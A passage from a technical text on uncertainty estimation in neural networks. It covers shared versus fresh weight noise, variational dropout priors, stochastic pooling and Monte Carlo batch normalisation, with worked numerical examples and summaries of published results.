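### One network, or a new one for every input

Prediction is different. Give the unit a second input, (2, 1). Its pre-activation has mean 0.7 and variance 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.17. If both inputs pass through the same randomly drawn weights, their pre-activations also have a covariance:

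Σᵢ xᵢx′ᵢσᵢ² = (1 × 2 × 0.04) + (2 × 1 × 0.01) = 0.10

| | Same weights for both inputs | Fresh noise for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at (1, 2) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Variance at (2, 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Covariance | 0.10 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.86 | 0 |
| Variance of the sum | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Each of the two predictions, taken alone, has the same distribution under both methods. But fresh noise understates the uncertainty in their sum and overstates the uncertainty in their difference. The second pre-activation is larger by 0.8 on average, and the order is reversed in about one draw in 6,000 with shared weights and about one in 18 with fresh noise.

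Fresh noise also prevents the network from using one input to learn about another. Under shared weights, measuring the first value exactly would reduce the variance of the second from 0.17 to 0.045. Under fresh noise, the variance would stay at 0.17 because the two values are independent.

Reusing one value of ζ for all inputs, as one can with a dropout mask, doesn't solve the problem, because the correlation becomes exactly 1 instead of 0.86. Because √δ isn't a linear function of the input, no choice of weights would produce the resulting pre-activations either. The simple remedy is to train with noise on the pre-activations and then draw whole weight matrices from the fitted Gaussians at prediction time. This gives up the savings in random numbers but keeps the faster training.

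### Why joint predictions matter

A marginal prediction gives probabilities for the label of one input, while a joint prediction gives them for the labels of several inputs together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two beliefs about a coin. One person thinks each toss independently comes up heads with probability 2/3. Another thinks the coin always lands the same way, with probability 2/3 that it's heads. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, but for ten tails in a row, the first person's probability is 1 in 59,049 and the second's is still 1/3.

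Their film example shows how this can lead to a bad decision. A service has to recommend two films to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. Film 1 is certain to please the first type and displease the second, and film 2 does the reverse. Films 3 and 4 each please one type with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.5. Individually, films 3 and 4 look better because each has a 0.62 chance of pleasing the user, compared with 0.5 for films 1 and 2. But the user will dislike both films 3 and 4 about 13% of the time, while films 1 and 2 together almost always include one the user likes. A system that treats its uncertainty about each film as independent can't account for this.

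The same issue arises in exploration with Thompson sampling, where a program repeatedly draws one plausible model of the world, takes the action that looks best under it, and updates on the result. If every action gets its own noise, the program is no longer acting on one model. With a thousand equally promising actions, it picks the one with the highest noise value, which is typically more than three standard deviations above the average.

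Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, measured how well common methods make joint predictions. They generated random two-class problems, trained several kinds of network on each, and scored predictions for one input at a time and for ten at once by their KL divergence from the true probabilities (lower is better). An ordinary network with no uncertainty method scored 0.129 on single inputs and 1.367 on groups of ten, dropout scored 0.128 and 1.347, and independent Gaussian weights scored 0.129 and 1.375. A sampling method that follows the posterior more closely scored 0.122 and 0.947, so it was only slightly better than the others on single inputs but much better on groups.

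The scoring procedure applies each sampled model to all ten inputs, so drawing new noise for each input probably isn't what hurt dropout here. The result for Gaussian weights supports this. Using one draw for all inputs preserves the correlations in the fitted distribution, but those correlations can be poor. Osband and colleagues then ran Thompson sampling with a thousand possible actions for 50,000 steps. The rewards lost to bad choices correlated strongly with the joint scores but not significantly with the marginal scores.

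Dropout can be used in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label. The usual score for an unlabelled image is the epistemic part of its uncertainty, but taking the ten highest-scoring images often yields ten near-copies of the same one. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the whole batch jointly, which requires using the same dropout masks for all images. On handwritten digits, with batches of ten, their method needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 120 when images were scored separately. To reach 95%, it needed 200, compared with 250. When the training set contained three noisy copies of every image, separate scoring did worse than choosing at random. However, they left the masks unfixed for separate scoring because the extra noise usually improved those scores, so fresh noise isn't always harmful, even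 in active learning.

A related task is to choose the labels that will help most on a known set of test inputs. Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, found that this makes better use of a model's uncertainty than ordinary active learning, and recommended it as a test of predicted correlations. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*, added the case of updating predictions on new data without retraining, and concluded that the field needs better approximate joint predictions.

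### Shared filters

Convolutional layers create the problem within a single image, because the pre-activations at all positions share the same random filter weights. If the two weights of the worked example form a filter that slides along the signal 1, 2, 1, it covers the patches (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the two pre-activations have a covariance of 0.10, as before. If the network samples them independently and a later layer averages them, the average has a variance of 0.0625 instead of 0.1125. The distribution of predictions for that one image then differs from the one random filters would give.

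Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) state in *Flipout* that exact local reparameterization works only for fully connected networks without weight sharing. This excludes convolutional networks, as well as recurrent networks, which reuse their weights at every time step. Some convolutional networks sample each position independently anyway, in effect giving every position its own filter.

Flipout is an alternative that keeps the noise on the weights. It draws one random perturbation of the weight matrix for the whole batch, then multiplies its entries by random signs that differ from example to example. If the perturbations are independent and symmetric around zero, the weights used for each example still have exactly the right distribution. The signs remove most of the covariance between examples. In the experiments, the gradient variance was inversely proportional to batch size, and Flipout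 took about twice the computation of a single shared perturbation. Flipout also uses the same perturbed filter everywhere within an image, so the covariance between positions is correct. For joint predictions, though, it needs the same remedy as local reparameterization, because the random signs also make a layer's outputs for different inputs uncorrelated.

### Gaussian and variational dropout

Ordinary dropout multiplies each input of a layer by zero or one. Gaussian dropout instead multiplies it by a Gaussian random number with mean 1 and variance α. Setting α = p/(1 − p) matches the mean and variance of ordinary dropout with rate p, so a rate of 0.5 corresponds to α = 1. Noise on an input has the same effect as scaling all the weights in that input's column by the same random factor, which Kingma and colleagues call type A.

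Their type B adds the noise after the inputs are multiplied by the weights. Each pre-activation is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean Σᵢ xᵢθᵢ and variance α Σᵢ xᵢ²θᵢ², where θᵢ are the trained weights. By the local reparameterization formula, independent Gaussian weights with mean θᵢ and variance αθᵢ² would give each pre-activation the same distribution.

Types A and B give each unit the same distribution, but the joint distribution of the units differs. In the earlier example of a layer with three inputs and two outputs, the inputs contributed (2, 2, −1) to the first output and (6, 0, 4) to the second. With α = 1, both types give variances of 9 and 52. Under type A, the outputs also have a covariance of 2 × 6 + 2 × 0 − 1 × 4 = 8, or a correlation of 0.37, while under type B they are independent.

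Variational dropout learns α from the data instead of fixing it, and can learn a separate value for each layer, unit or even weight. Learning α requires a KL term, and therefore a prior. Kingma and colleagues wanted a prior under which ordinary Gaussian dropout, with fixed α and no weight decay, would already be variational inference. This requires the KL term not to depend on θ.

Only the log-uniform prior, p(w) ∝ 1/|w|, has this property. It treats a weight between 0.01 and 0.1 as exactly as plausible as one between 1 and 10. To see why it works, write a random weight as w = θε. Its entropy is the entropy of ε plus log|θ|, and this enters the KL divergence with a minus sign. The prior contributes the average of log|w|, which equals log|θ| plus the average of log|ε|. The two log|θ| terms cancel, leaving a function of α alone:

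−KL ≈ constant + 0.5 log α + 1.161α − 1.502α² + 0.586α³

This expression increases with α over the permitted range, so the prior favours more noise, while the likelihood favours less. Raising α from 0.25 to 1 lowers the KL term by about 0.73 per weight. Kingma and colleagues capped α at 1, which corresponds to a dropout rate of 0.5, because training tended to get stuck at larger values.

On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, learned rates gave classification error equal to or lower than fixed rates at every network size tested. The gain was largest for small networks, which learned much lower rates. The best results came from dividing the KL term by three, which departs from the variational objective. These comparisons all measured accuracy, so they support learned rates as a way to train a network but don't show that the uncertainty estimates are good.

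*Semi-Supervised Learning with Variational Bayesian Inference and Maximum Uncertainty Regularization* (Do, Tran and Venkatesh, 2021) added variational dropout to an image classifier trained with few labelled examples and cut its error on CIFAR-10 by 2 to 2.7 percentage points. The paper also treats a weight as unnecessary if its learned noise corresponds to a dropout rate of 0.95 or more, which requires α to go far above 1.

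### A prior that does not add up to one

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) point out in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that the log-uniform prior is improper, meaning that the area under 1/|w| is infinite and no constant can rescale it to a total probability of one. Improper priors are sometimes safe to use because the data can still lead to a proper posterior, but here that generally fails. The area near w = 0 is itself infinite, and it stays infinite when the prior is multiplied by a likelihood that is continuous and above zero at that point, as it is for nearly every neural network. Hron and colleagues had made this argument a year earlier in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017).

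Computers store only a finite range of numbers, so in practice the prior is cut off somewhere. The cut-off can't be left to the number format, though, because it strongly affects the posterior. Hron and colleagues show this with a model that has one weight, w, and one observation, where the probability of the observed label is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Their formula gives a posterior mean of about 1.9 if the size of w can range from 0.1 to 10, and about 72 if it can range from 0.001 to 1,000. Widening the range in other ways can push the mean towards zero or any positive number.

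Training still works because the variational objective stays finite. The KL term depends only on the ratio of a weight's squared mean to its variance, and it pushes that ratio down. Hron and colleagues conclude that variational dropout with this prior is a form of penalised maximum likelihood, which fits the data while discouraging weights that are large relative to their noise. Under this interpretation, dividing the KL term by three is acceptable. But because no posterior exists, the spread of the predictions can't be treated as an approximation to one.

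A different prior can fix much of this. Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and learn its variance during training. The best variance is θ²(1 + α), which makes the KL term ½ log(1 + 1/α). This term again does not depend on θ, so for fixed α the objective is the same as in Gaussian dropout. With learned α, the two methods gave comparable results. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) obtains a similar match at a fixed rate in a different way. The empirical-Bayes prior is proper, but it depends on the trained weights, so it is not really a statement of what was plausible before seeing the data.

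*BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026), a method for adapting large models, has a prior of this kind. It builds on LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. BaLoRA puts multiplicative Gaussian noise on the first matrix and samples it by local reparameterization. The second matrix then turns a few random numbers into noise on many outputs, with the correct correlations between the outputs for one input. On eight commonsense reasoning tests with Llama-3-8B, accuracy was about 5% higher in relative terms than with ordinary LoRA. In predictions of an electronic property of porous crystals, BaLoRA's uncertainty tracked its errors better than the spread of several separately adapted models did.

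BaLoRA, however, moves further from a posterior over weights. A small extra network sets α separately for each input, so the distribution over the weights changes with the input. The predictions therefore don't come from a single distribution over networks, whether or not inputs share random draws.

### Distributions on lines and points

Hron and colleagues' second objection concerns type A noise and ordinary dropout, and would hold even with a sound prior. The KL divergence from q to p is finite only if q gives zero probability to every set that p gives zero probability to. Under type A noise, each column of the weight matrix is a multiple of one trained vector, so all its possible values lie on a line. An ordinary prior gives that line probability zero, while q gives it probability one. Ordinary dropout has the same problem because each column can take only two values. In both cases the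 standard variational objective is undefined and cannot be optimised.

Treating only the multipliers as random avoids the conflict, because the KL divergence between their prior and posterior is well defined. But the trained vectors then become ordinary parameters with no prior to regularize them. Since these vectors contain nearly all the numbers in the network, the network may overfit.

Toure and Stephens (2026) deliberately choose a singular distribution in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*. They write each weight matrix as the product of two thin random matrices and put both the prior and the approximation on these factors. The KL divergence is well defined because both distributions cover the same restricted set of weight matrices. Their networks detected unfamiliar inputs much better than networks with independent Gaussian weights and used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble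 of five networks, although the ensembles could still predict familiar data better. The method approximates the posterior of a model whose weight matrices must have this form, rather than the posterior of the unrestricted network.

Hron and colleagues instead repair the objective. Gal and Ghahramani had blurred each point into a very narrow Gaussian, and Gal's thesis also proposed replacing all the distributions by versions on a fine grid. For distributions on points, Hron and colleagues prove that both approaches have the same limit. As the blur or the grid spacing shrinks, the KL divergence grows without bound, but the growing part is the same for every distribution of the same kind. Subtracting it leaves a finite quantity, the quasi-KL divergence:

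QKL = E_q[log q − log π]

Here π is the prior density. For a distribution on points, q stands for the probability of each point, and for one on a line it is the density along the line. A column that ordinary dropout sets to zero with probability p, and otherwise leaves at its trained value m, gives under a Gaussian prior with variance 1/l²

QKL = (1 − p)(l²/2)‖m‖² − H(p) + constant

The first term is the weight decay in the dropout loss, and the second is the entropy term needed to learn p in Concrete Dropout. So the objective people were already training with is the right one for this divergence. The original derivation reached it only approximately. Hron and colleagues' derivation doesn't need the original's assumptions about the layers and weights, or an arbitrary blur width. Their theorem does require a proper prior, so it can't justify Gaussian dropout with the log-uniform prior.

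The quasi-KL gives dropout a well-defined objective, but it can be negative, so it isn't a true measure of distance. For example, it is about −2.1 for a prior standard deviation of 0.1, a trained weight of 0.01 and a dropout rate of 0.5. The objective built on it is also no longer a lower bound on log p(D), which one would use to compare priors. Choosing the prior's length-scale l by optimising this objective can therefore favour priors that happen to suit dropout, which may be why practitioners have to tune l on held-out data.

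Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL gives a sensible approximation to the posterior. They solve one simple case, where the target is an ordinary Gaussian and the approximation must lie on a line or a flat surface. The best approximation lies along the directions in which the target varies most, which are the directions that principal component analysis finds. For a two-dimensional target with variance 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, the best approximation on a line has the correct variance of 4 along the line but zero variance in the other direction.

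## Stochastic pooling

Dropout masks and Gaussian dropout noise have the same distribution for every image, whereas stochastic pooling samples from a distribution computed from each image's activations. The code looks much like dropout, and a user can still average over random passes, but the noise on the units can no longer be converted into one distribution over weights.

### Sampling one location

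In a convolutional network, a pooling layer shrinks each filter's feature map by replacing small regions, often 2×2 or 3×3 positions, with a single number each. Average pooling uses the mean of the region, and max pooling uses the largest value. Both make the next layer less sensitive to where in the region a feature appeared.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed picking the value at random to reduce overfitting. Average pooling dilutes a strong response with the zeros around it, and max pooling, in their experience, overfits easily. Their rule divides each activation in a region by the region's total:

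pᵢ = aᵢ / Σₖ aₖ

The layer then samples one location with these probabilities and outputs the activation it finds there. The activations can't be negative, which ReLU guarantees. For a 2×2 region with activations (0, 1, 3, 0), the probabilities are (0, 0.25, 0.75, 0), so the output is 1 a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise:

mean = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5

variance = 0.25 × (1 − 2.5)² + 0.75 × (3 − 2.5)² = 0.75

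Max pooling would output 3 and average pooling 1. During training, the network samples a location separately for every region in every layer and for every example, and the gradient flows back only through the sampled location.

The variance depends on how much the nonzero activations differ. In the region (0, 0, 3, 0), only one location can be chosen, so the output is always 3. In (2, 2, 2, 2), each location is equally likely to be chosen, but the output is always 2. Doubling every activation in the worked example leaves the probabilities unchanged and quadruples the variance to 3.

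### Random passes at test time

On CIFAR-10, the network that Zeiler and Fergus trained with stochastic pooling had a test error of 15.13%, against 19.40% with max pooling and 19.24% with average pooling. For prediction they normally replaced the random choice with its mean, Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ, which is 2.5 in the example. They call this probability weighting, and it needs only one deterministic pass. In a separate experiment they kept one trained network and varied the pooling at test time:

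| Pooling at test time | Passes | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random location | 1 | 17.49% |
| Random locations, outputs averaged | 10 | 15.51% |
| Random locations, outputs averaged | 100 | 15.12% |
| Probability weighting | 1 | 15.20% |
| Max pooling | 1 | 17.66% |
| Average pooling | 1 | 53.50% |

These error rates are now of historical interest, but the pattern is informative. Ten passes recover more than four-fifths of the improvement that a hundred passes give. A hundred passes then do no better than probability weighting, since the gap of 0.08 points is eight images out of 10,000. Averaging has therefore removed the noise that sampling added and gained nothing measurable beyond that. The large improvement over max pooling came from the randomness during training. (Average pooling does so badly because its outputs have the wrong scale for this network, as with the 1 in place of 2.5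 above.)

Random pooling also works poorly when added only at test time. When Zeiler and Fergus applied it to a network trained with max pooling, the error rose from 19.40% to 32.75%.

"Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" describes the procedure as model averaging, because each choice of one location per pooling region defines a different network. With d regions of n locations there are nᵈ choices, which for 10,000 regions of size 2×2 is more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. The true number is smaller, since locations with zero activation are never chosen. More importantly, the number of networks has no bearing on whether the average is Bayesian, which requires weighting each network by how well it explains the training data.

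The experiment measured accuracy but not calibration. Two methods with the same error can produce different probabilities. Suppose a network turns the pooled value s into a probability for the first of two classes by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−4(s − 2))). In the worked example, s = 1 gives 0.02 and s = 3 gives 0.98, so the average over random passes is 0.74. Probability weighting sets s to 2.5, which gives 0.88. Both methods choose the first class, and determining which probability is better calibrated would require the true labels for many such images.

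The mismatch can also affect the rest of the network. *Stochastic Subsampling With Average Pooling* (2024) points out that probability weighting preserves the mean of the pooled value but not its mean square. In the example, the mean square is 7 under sampling and 2.5² = 6.25 under weighting. The difference of 0.75 is the variance that weighting removes, and this change may hurt networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and variance.

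### Why there is no posterior over weights

Once the locations are fixed, pooling is multiplication by a matrix of zeros and ones. For a region with activations (0, 1, 3, 0), the matrix is the single row (0 0 1 0) with probability 0.75 and (0 1 0 0) with probability 0.25. This resembles dropout, but the distribution over matrices depends on the image, so there is no single distribution over networks. If a second image has activations (3, 0, 0, 1) in the same region, the only possible rows are (1 0 0 0) and (0 0 0 1).

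Sharing a draw between images doesn't solve this problem. A dropout mask drawn for one image can be used on any other, but here either location that could be drawn for the first image would give an output of zero on the second. When Zeiler and Fergus reconstructed pictures from the chosen locations, choosing them uniformly at random instead of using the image-specific probabilities destroyed almost all the structure in the picture, especially in the lower layers.

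One could instead share a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 across all images, and choose the first location where the running total of the probabilities exceeds u. Every image would then go through the same function, but it would have jumps. With u = 0.3, the region (0, 1, 3, 0) gives 3, because the running total is only 0.25 at the second location. If the second activation rises from 1 to 1.3, the running total at that location reaches 0.302 and the output falls to 1.3. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so no setting of its weights could produce this function.

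A different pooling rule avoids the dependence on the image. *S3Pool* (2016) describes a layer that takes the maximum around every position and then keeps randomly sampled rows and columns of the feature map. If the sampling ignores the activations, the same selection can apply to every image, as a dropout mask can. The distribution over selection matrices would then be fixed, but it would still be chosen by the designer rather than learned from the training data.

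The other obstacle to a Bayesian reading is that the randomness need not shrink as the network sees more data. Zeiler and Fergus use no prior over locations and no KL term. Their weight decay penalises large filters but doesn't directly affect how random the choice of location is. A posterior over the filters would normally narrow with more relevant data. With stochastic pooling, the filters can settle on exact values that produce (0, 1, 3, 0), and the pooled value's variance is then 0.75 whether the network has trained on a thousand images or a million. Training may, but need not, make later layers less sensitive to the choice.

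The spread mainly reflects how much a prediction depends on where features appear. Zeiler and Fergus compare their method to max pooling over many copies of the image with small local deformations. Sensitivity to such deformations may be useful to know, but it can be low on images that the network has no basis for classifying. For example, a plain grey image produces the same activation at every position of a feature map, except near the borders, so random pooling adds almost no spread, even if the network was trained only on photographs of animals.

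### Adding a prior over the choice

A random choice that depends on the input can have a proper variational objective. In *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021) group units into blocks. One randomly chosen unit in each block passes on its value, and the others output zero. This method chooses between different filters at the same position, whereas stochastic pooling chooses between positions for the same filter. A unit with value a wins with probability proportional to eᵃ, so values of 1 and 3 give probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The prior makes every unit in a block equally likely to win, and the training objective includes the KL divergence from that prior, which is 0.33 for these probabilities. At prediction time the network samples winners and can average several passes.

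This makes the choice of winner a hidden variable with a prior, but each image has its own hidden variables, so each added training image adds another set of KL terms. These terms therefore keep their influence as data accumulate, unlike the single KL term for a distribution over weights. *Nonparametric Bayesian Deep Networks with Local Competition*, by Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2018), describes an earlier version of the design with a separate Gaussian distribution over the weights. Only that distribution could represent uncertainty about the weights. The 2018 design was meant to compress networks, and the 2021 experiments measured accuracy and resistance to deliberately altered images, so neither paper's results show how good the uncertainty estimates are.

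### Pooling noise that comes from the weights

In *Probabilistic Binary Neural Networks*, Peters and Welling (2018) derive random pooling from random weights. Each weight in their network is −1 or +1, with a learned probability. A pre-activation is then a sum of many independent random terms, so it is approximately Gaussian, and local reparameterization gives its mean and variance.

The inputs to max pooling are now Gaussian random variables, and their maximum isn't Gaussian, which would complicate the next step. Peters and Welling therefore draw one number from each Gaussian and select the location with the largest draw, so each location is selected with the probability that its pre-activation is the largest. The layer discards the draws, passes on the mean and variance of the pre-activation at the selected location, and then samples an output of −1 or +1.

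Take two locations whose pre-activations have means 1 and 3 and equal variances:

| Variance of each pre-activation | Chance of selecting the location with mean 1 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 24% |
| 1 | 7.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% |

Given activations of 1 and 3, Zeiler and Fergus's rule picks the 1 with 25% probability, however certain the weights are. When the randomness comes from uncertainty about the weights instead, the choice becomes less random if the data narrow the distribution over weights, and it becomes ordinary max pooling when the weights are fixed.

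The connection is only approximate because the method samples the locations independently, even though they share a filter. If the pre-activations in the first row had a correlation of 0.8, a random filter would produce the higher pre-activation at the location with the lower mean in about 6% of draws instead of 24%.

Peters and Welling also depart from variational inference in training. With a uniform prior over the binary weights, the variational objective would reward a high-entropy distribution over them. Because Peters and Welling wanted a single accurate network more than a posterior, they replace this reward with a small penalty on the variance of the weights, which pushes the distribution towards certainty.

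At test time, Peters and Welling replace random pooling with ordinary max pooling, after drawing a complete set of binary weights that they use for all the test data. This is weight noise with one draw shared across inputs, so joint predictions are well defined. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.6% with the most likely weights, 90.7% with an average of five sampled networks and 91.2% with sixteen. When they ranked test images by uncertainty and plotted the error rate among the most certain ones, the variance between the sampled networks predicted errors better than the highest class probability from a single network. They do not report ECE.

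### Random pooling as a source of uncertainty estimates

Later work has mostly used random pooling as a training method. *Stochastic Subsampling With Average Pooling* averages a random subset of each region during training and the whole region at test time. *Multiple Sclerosis Identification by 14-Layer Convolutional Neural Network* applies Zeiler and Fergus's rule to medical images to avoid overfitting. *Deep Nets with Subsampling Layers Unwittingly Discard Useful Activations at Test-Time* (2024) revisits the discarded positions at test time, but it searches them with a learned criterion to improve performance.

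No published study appears to sample spatial pooling at test time and report calibration, so there are no ECE figures to compare with those for dropout. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) compares its method with seven others, but none of the eight randomises the pooling.

Among methods tested for uncertainty estimation, random attention is the most similar to stochastic pooling. A transformer's attention layer computes a weighted average over positions in a sequence, with weights that depend on the input, much as probability weighting does over a pooling region. Pei, Wang and Szarvas (2021), in *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention*, sample those weights from a smoothed version of a random choice among positions. A hand-tuned temperature controls how close the sample comes to picking a single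 position. A second version adds an earlier random step that matches each position to a small set of learned reference vectors.

They trained the models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then tested them with ten random passes on more film reviews and on 500 customer reviews of other kinds:

| Method | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on customer reviews | Standard deviation on customer reviews |
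|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 87.0% | 63.4% | 0.8 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 86.9% | 64.2% | 1.6 |
| Random attention, temperature 1 | 82.6% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| Random attention, temperature 40 | 87.4% | 63.8% | 0.3 |
| Two-step random attention | 87.6% | 67.1% | 0.4 |

The two-step version has a good combination of accuracies, but the evidence about uncertainty is weak. The standard deviation measures how much accuracy on the whole test set changed between runs, and predictions for individual reviews can change from pass to pass while that accuracy stays the same. Pei and colleagues also wanted high uncertainty on unfamiliar data, but by their own measure dropout and the ensemble had higher uncertainty on the review task. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, random attention varied more than dropout on unfamiliar sentences. Neither experiment includes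 a calibration score.

Cádiz-Leyton, Cabrera-Vives and colleagues (2024) tested the method more directly in *Uncertainty estimation for time series classification*. They classified variable stars from changes in brightness and checked whether uncertainty could identify the misclassified ones. They compared two-step random attention, dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and a hybrid that kept the learned reference vectors but took its randomness from dropout instead of sampled attention weights. The hybrid identified misclassified stars best on all three sky surveys when the variance of the predicted probabilities was the score, although on one survey its lead was barely larger than the reported error.

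## Random batch statistics and randomly skipped layers

Many image classifiers contain no dropout, but their ordinary training is random in other ways. Batch normalisation rescales every unit using the mean and standard deviation of a randomly chosen batch of examples, and stochastic depth randomly skips whole groups of layers. A user can leave either kind of noise on at prediction time. Unlike stochastic pooling, both methods can produce one complete network per random draw.

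### How a batch shifts and scales a unit

During training, batch normalisation takes a unit's pre-activation h, subtracts the batch mean m and divides by the batch standard deviation s. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. At test time, software normally replaces m and s with running averages, which approximate the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the whole training set, so the output no longer depends on a randomly drawn batch.

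Suppose μ = 2 and σ = 2, and an image produces h = 5. The exact normalised value is 1.5. A batch of four training images might give different statistics:

```
batch values (1, 3, 0, 4)    m = 2, s = 1.58    (5 - 2)/1.58 = 1.90
batch values (0, 2, 4, 6)    m = 3, s = 2.24    (5 - 3)/2.24 = 0.89
```

For any one draw of m and s, the layer is equivalent to an ordinary layer with different weights, because

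γ(w·x + b − m)/s + β = (γ/s)w·x + [γ(b − m)/s + β]

*Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (2026) makes the same point about the fixed statistics used at test time. Dropout on a layer's inputs scales the columns of the weight matrix, whereas batch normalisation scales its rows, so all the weights into a unit share one random factor. Batch normalisation also changes the bias. Because there are only two random numbers per unit, the distribution over the weights is again singular.

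Shekhovtsov and Flach (2018), in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning*, separate the noise from the exact normalisation:

(h − m)/s = [(h − μ)/σ + V]·U, with V = (μ − m)/σ and U = σ/s

If the pre-activations are independent and roughly normal, *V* has variance 1/*n* for a batch of *n* values, and *U* is close to 1 with variance of about 1/(2*n*). A value *a* standard deviations from the mean therefore gets noise with variance of about (1 + *a*²/2)/*n*. For the image above, *a* is 1.5, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.26 with a batch of 32 and 0.05 with a batch of 1,024.

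In a convolutional layer, n is the batch size times the number of positions in the feature map, which makes the noise even smaller. Shekhovtsov and Flach measured U in the nine layers of a small network and found standard deviations between 2% and 7%. A dropout rate of about 0.5% would produce multiplicative noise with a standard deviation of 7%.

### Monte Carlo batch normalisation

Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, use the noise in batch statistics to make predictions. They train the network as usual. At test time they draw a random batch from the training set, of the same size as in training, and use its statistics to normalize the activations for the new input. They repeat this T times and combine the outputs as in Monte Carlo dropout.

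In the variational argument for batch normalisation, the batch means and standard deviations are the random parameters, while the weights, scales and shifts are ordinary parameters to optimise. Randomly choosing a batch draws these statistics from the approximating distribution q. Ordinary training then minimises the negative log-likelihood under that draw, plus weight decay. This matches variational inference if the weight decay has the same gradient as the KL term, up to a constant factor.

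The match requires batch normalisation in every layer, no learned scales or shifts, uncorrelated units within each layer, a large training set and large batches. The last condition is a problem because large batches remove the noise. The argument also implies strange priors. The prior on each batch mean is infinitely wide. The prior on each standard deviation is a Gaussian centred on zero, so it allows negative values, which a standard deviation can't take. This prior also narrows as the training set grows, but a prior shouldn't depend on how many examples someone later collects.

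A more basic problem is that the spread of m and s measures the error from estimating μ and σ with only one batch, not uncertainty about which weights explain the data. The weights and the training set together determine μ and σ.

Atanov, Ashukha and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Batch Normalization*, give a more modest justification. They show that training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of a model whose normalisation statistics are random. Averaging over batches at test time is then consistent with training, and the justification doesn't require a posterior over the weights.

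Teye and colleagues tested the method on eight regression datasets, using networks with two hidden layers. Their main measure is a rescaled version of the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. A score of 0% means the method did no better than the same network with a constant variance, and 100% means it matched the best possible variance for every test point, chosen after seeing the outcome. The table also shows the unscaled NLL.

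| Dataset | Gain over constant variance, batch normalisation | Gain over constant variance, dropout | NLL, batch normalisation | NLL, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 8.5% | 3.1% | 2.38 | 2.35 |
| Concrete strength | 3.9% | 0.9% | 3.45 | 2.94 |
| Energy efficiency | 5.8% | 1.4% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Robot arm | 2.9% | 1.8% | −1.21 | −1.24 |
| Power plant | 0.2% | −0.4% | 2.75 | 2.72 |
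| Protein structure | 2.7% | 1.0% | 2.73 | 2.70 |
| Red wine | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | −56.4% | 21.4% | 1.39 | 2.57 |

Batch normalisation leads on six datasets by the first measure, which compares each network with its own constant-variance version. Dropout leads on seven by NLL, which also improves when the mean is more accurate. Most of the gains are small by either measure. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had an NLL of 0.32. One random pass gave 0.36, two gave 0.32, and 32 gave 0.28.

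Running a whole batch through the network for every draw takes a lot of computation, so Atanov and colleagues instead fit a simple distribution to each layer's means and standard deviations and sample from it. On five classes of CIFAR-10, this gave a ResNet-18 an NLL of 0.255, against 0.138 for an ensemble of six networks. Adding the random statistics to the ensemble lowered its NLL to 0.110. On their own, the random statistics left the predictions more overconfident than dropout or ensembles did.

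### The objection from batch size

*On Batch Normalisation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2020) is the best-known critique. In it, Mukhoti, Dokania and colleagues point out that batch statistics approach the population values as batches grow, so epistemic uncertainty goes to zero. To test this, they trained one network on CIFAR-10 and two on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with various batch sizes. For the Fashion-MNIST networks, epistemic uncertainty was almost zero at batch sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, even on handwritten digits, which the networks had never seen. Accuracy barely changed across batch sizes.

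This part of the critique is correct, and the appendix by Teye and colleagues already contained evidence for it. On the concrete dataset, their gain over constant variance fell from 6.0% with batches of 16 to zero with batches of 1,024. With batches of 8, the score was −34.5%.

Mukhoti and colleagues go further and say that the network can no longer distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they compare levels of uncertainty and don't report AUROC. When the noise is small, quadrupling n divides the variance of every prediction by about four, which leaves the ranking of inputs nearly unchanged. Large batches make the uncertainty too small to use as a probability, but it may still help detect unfamiliar inputs.

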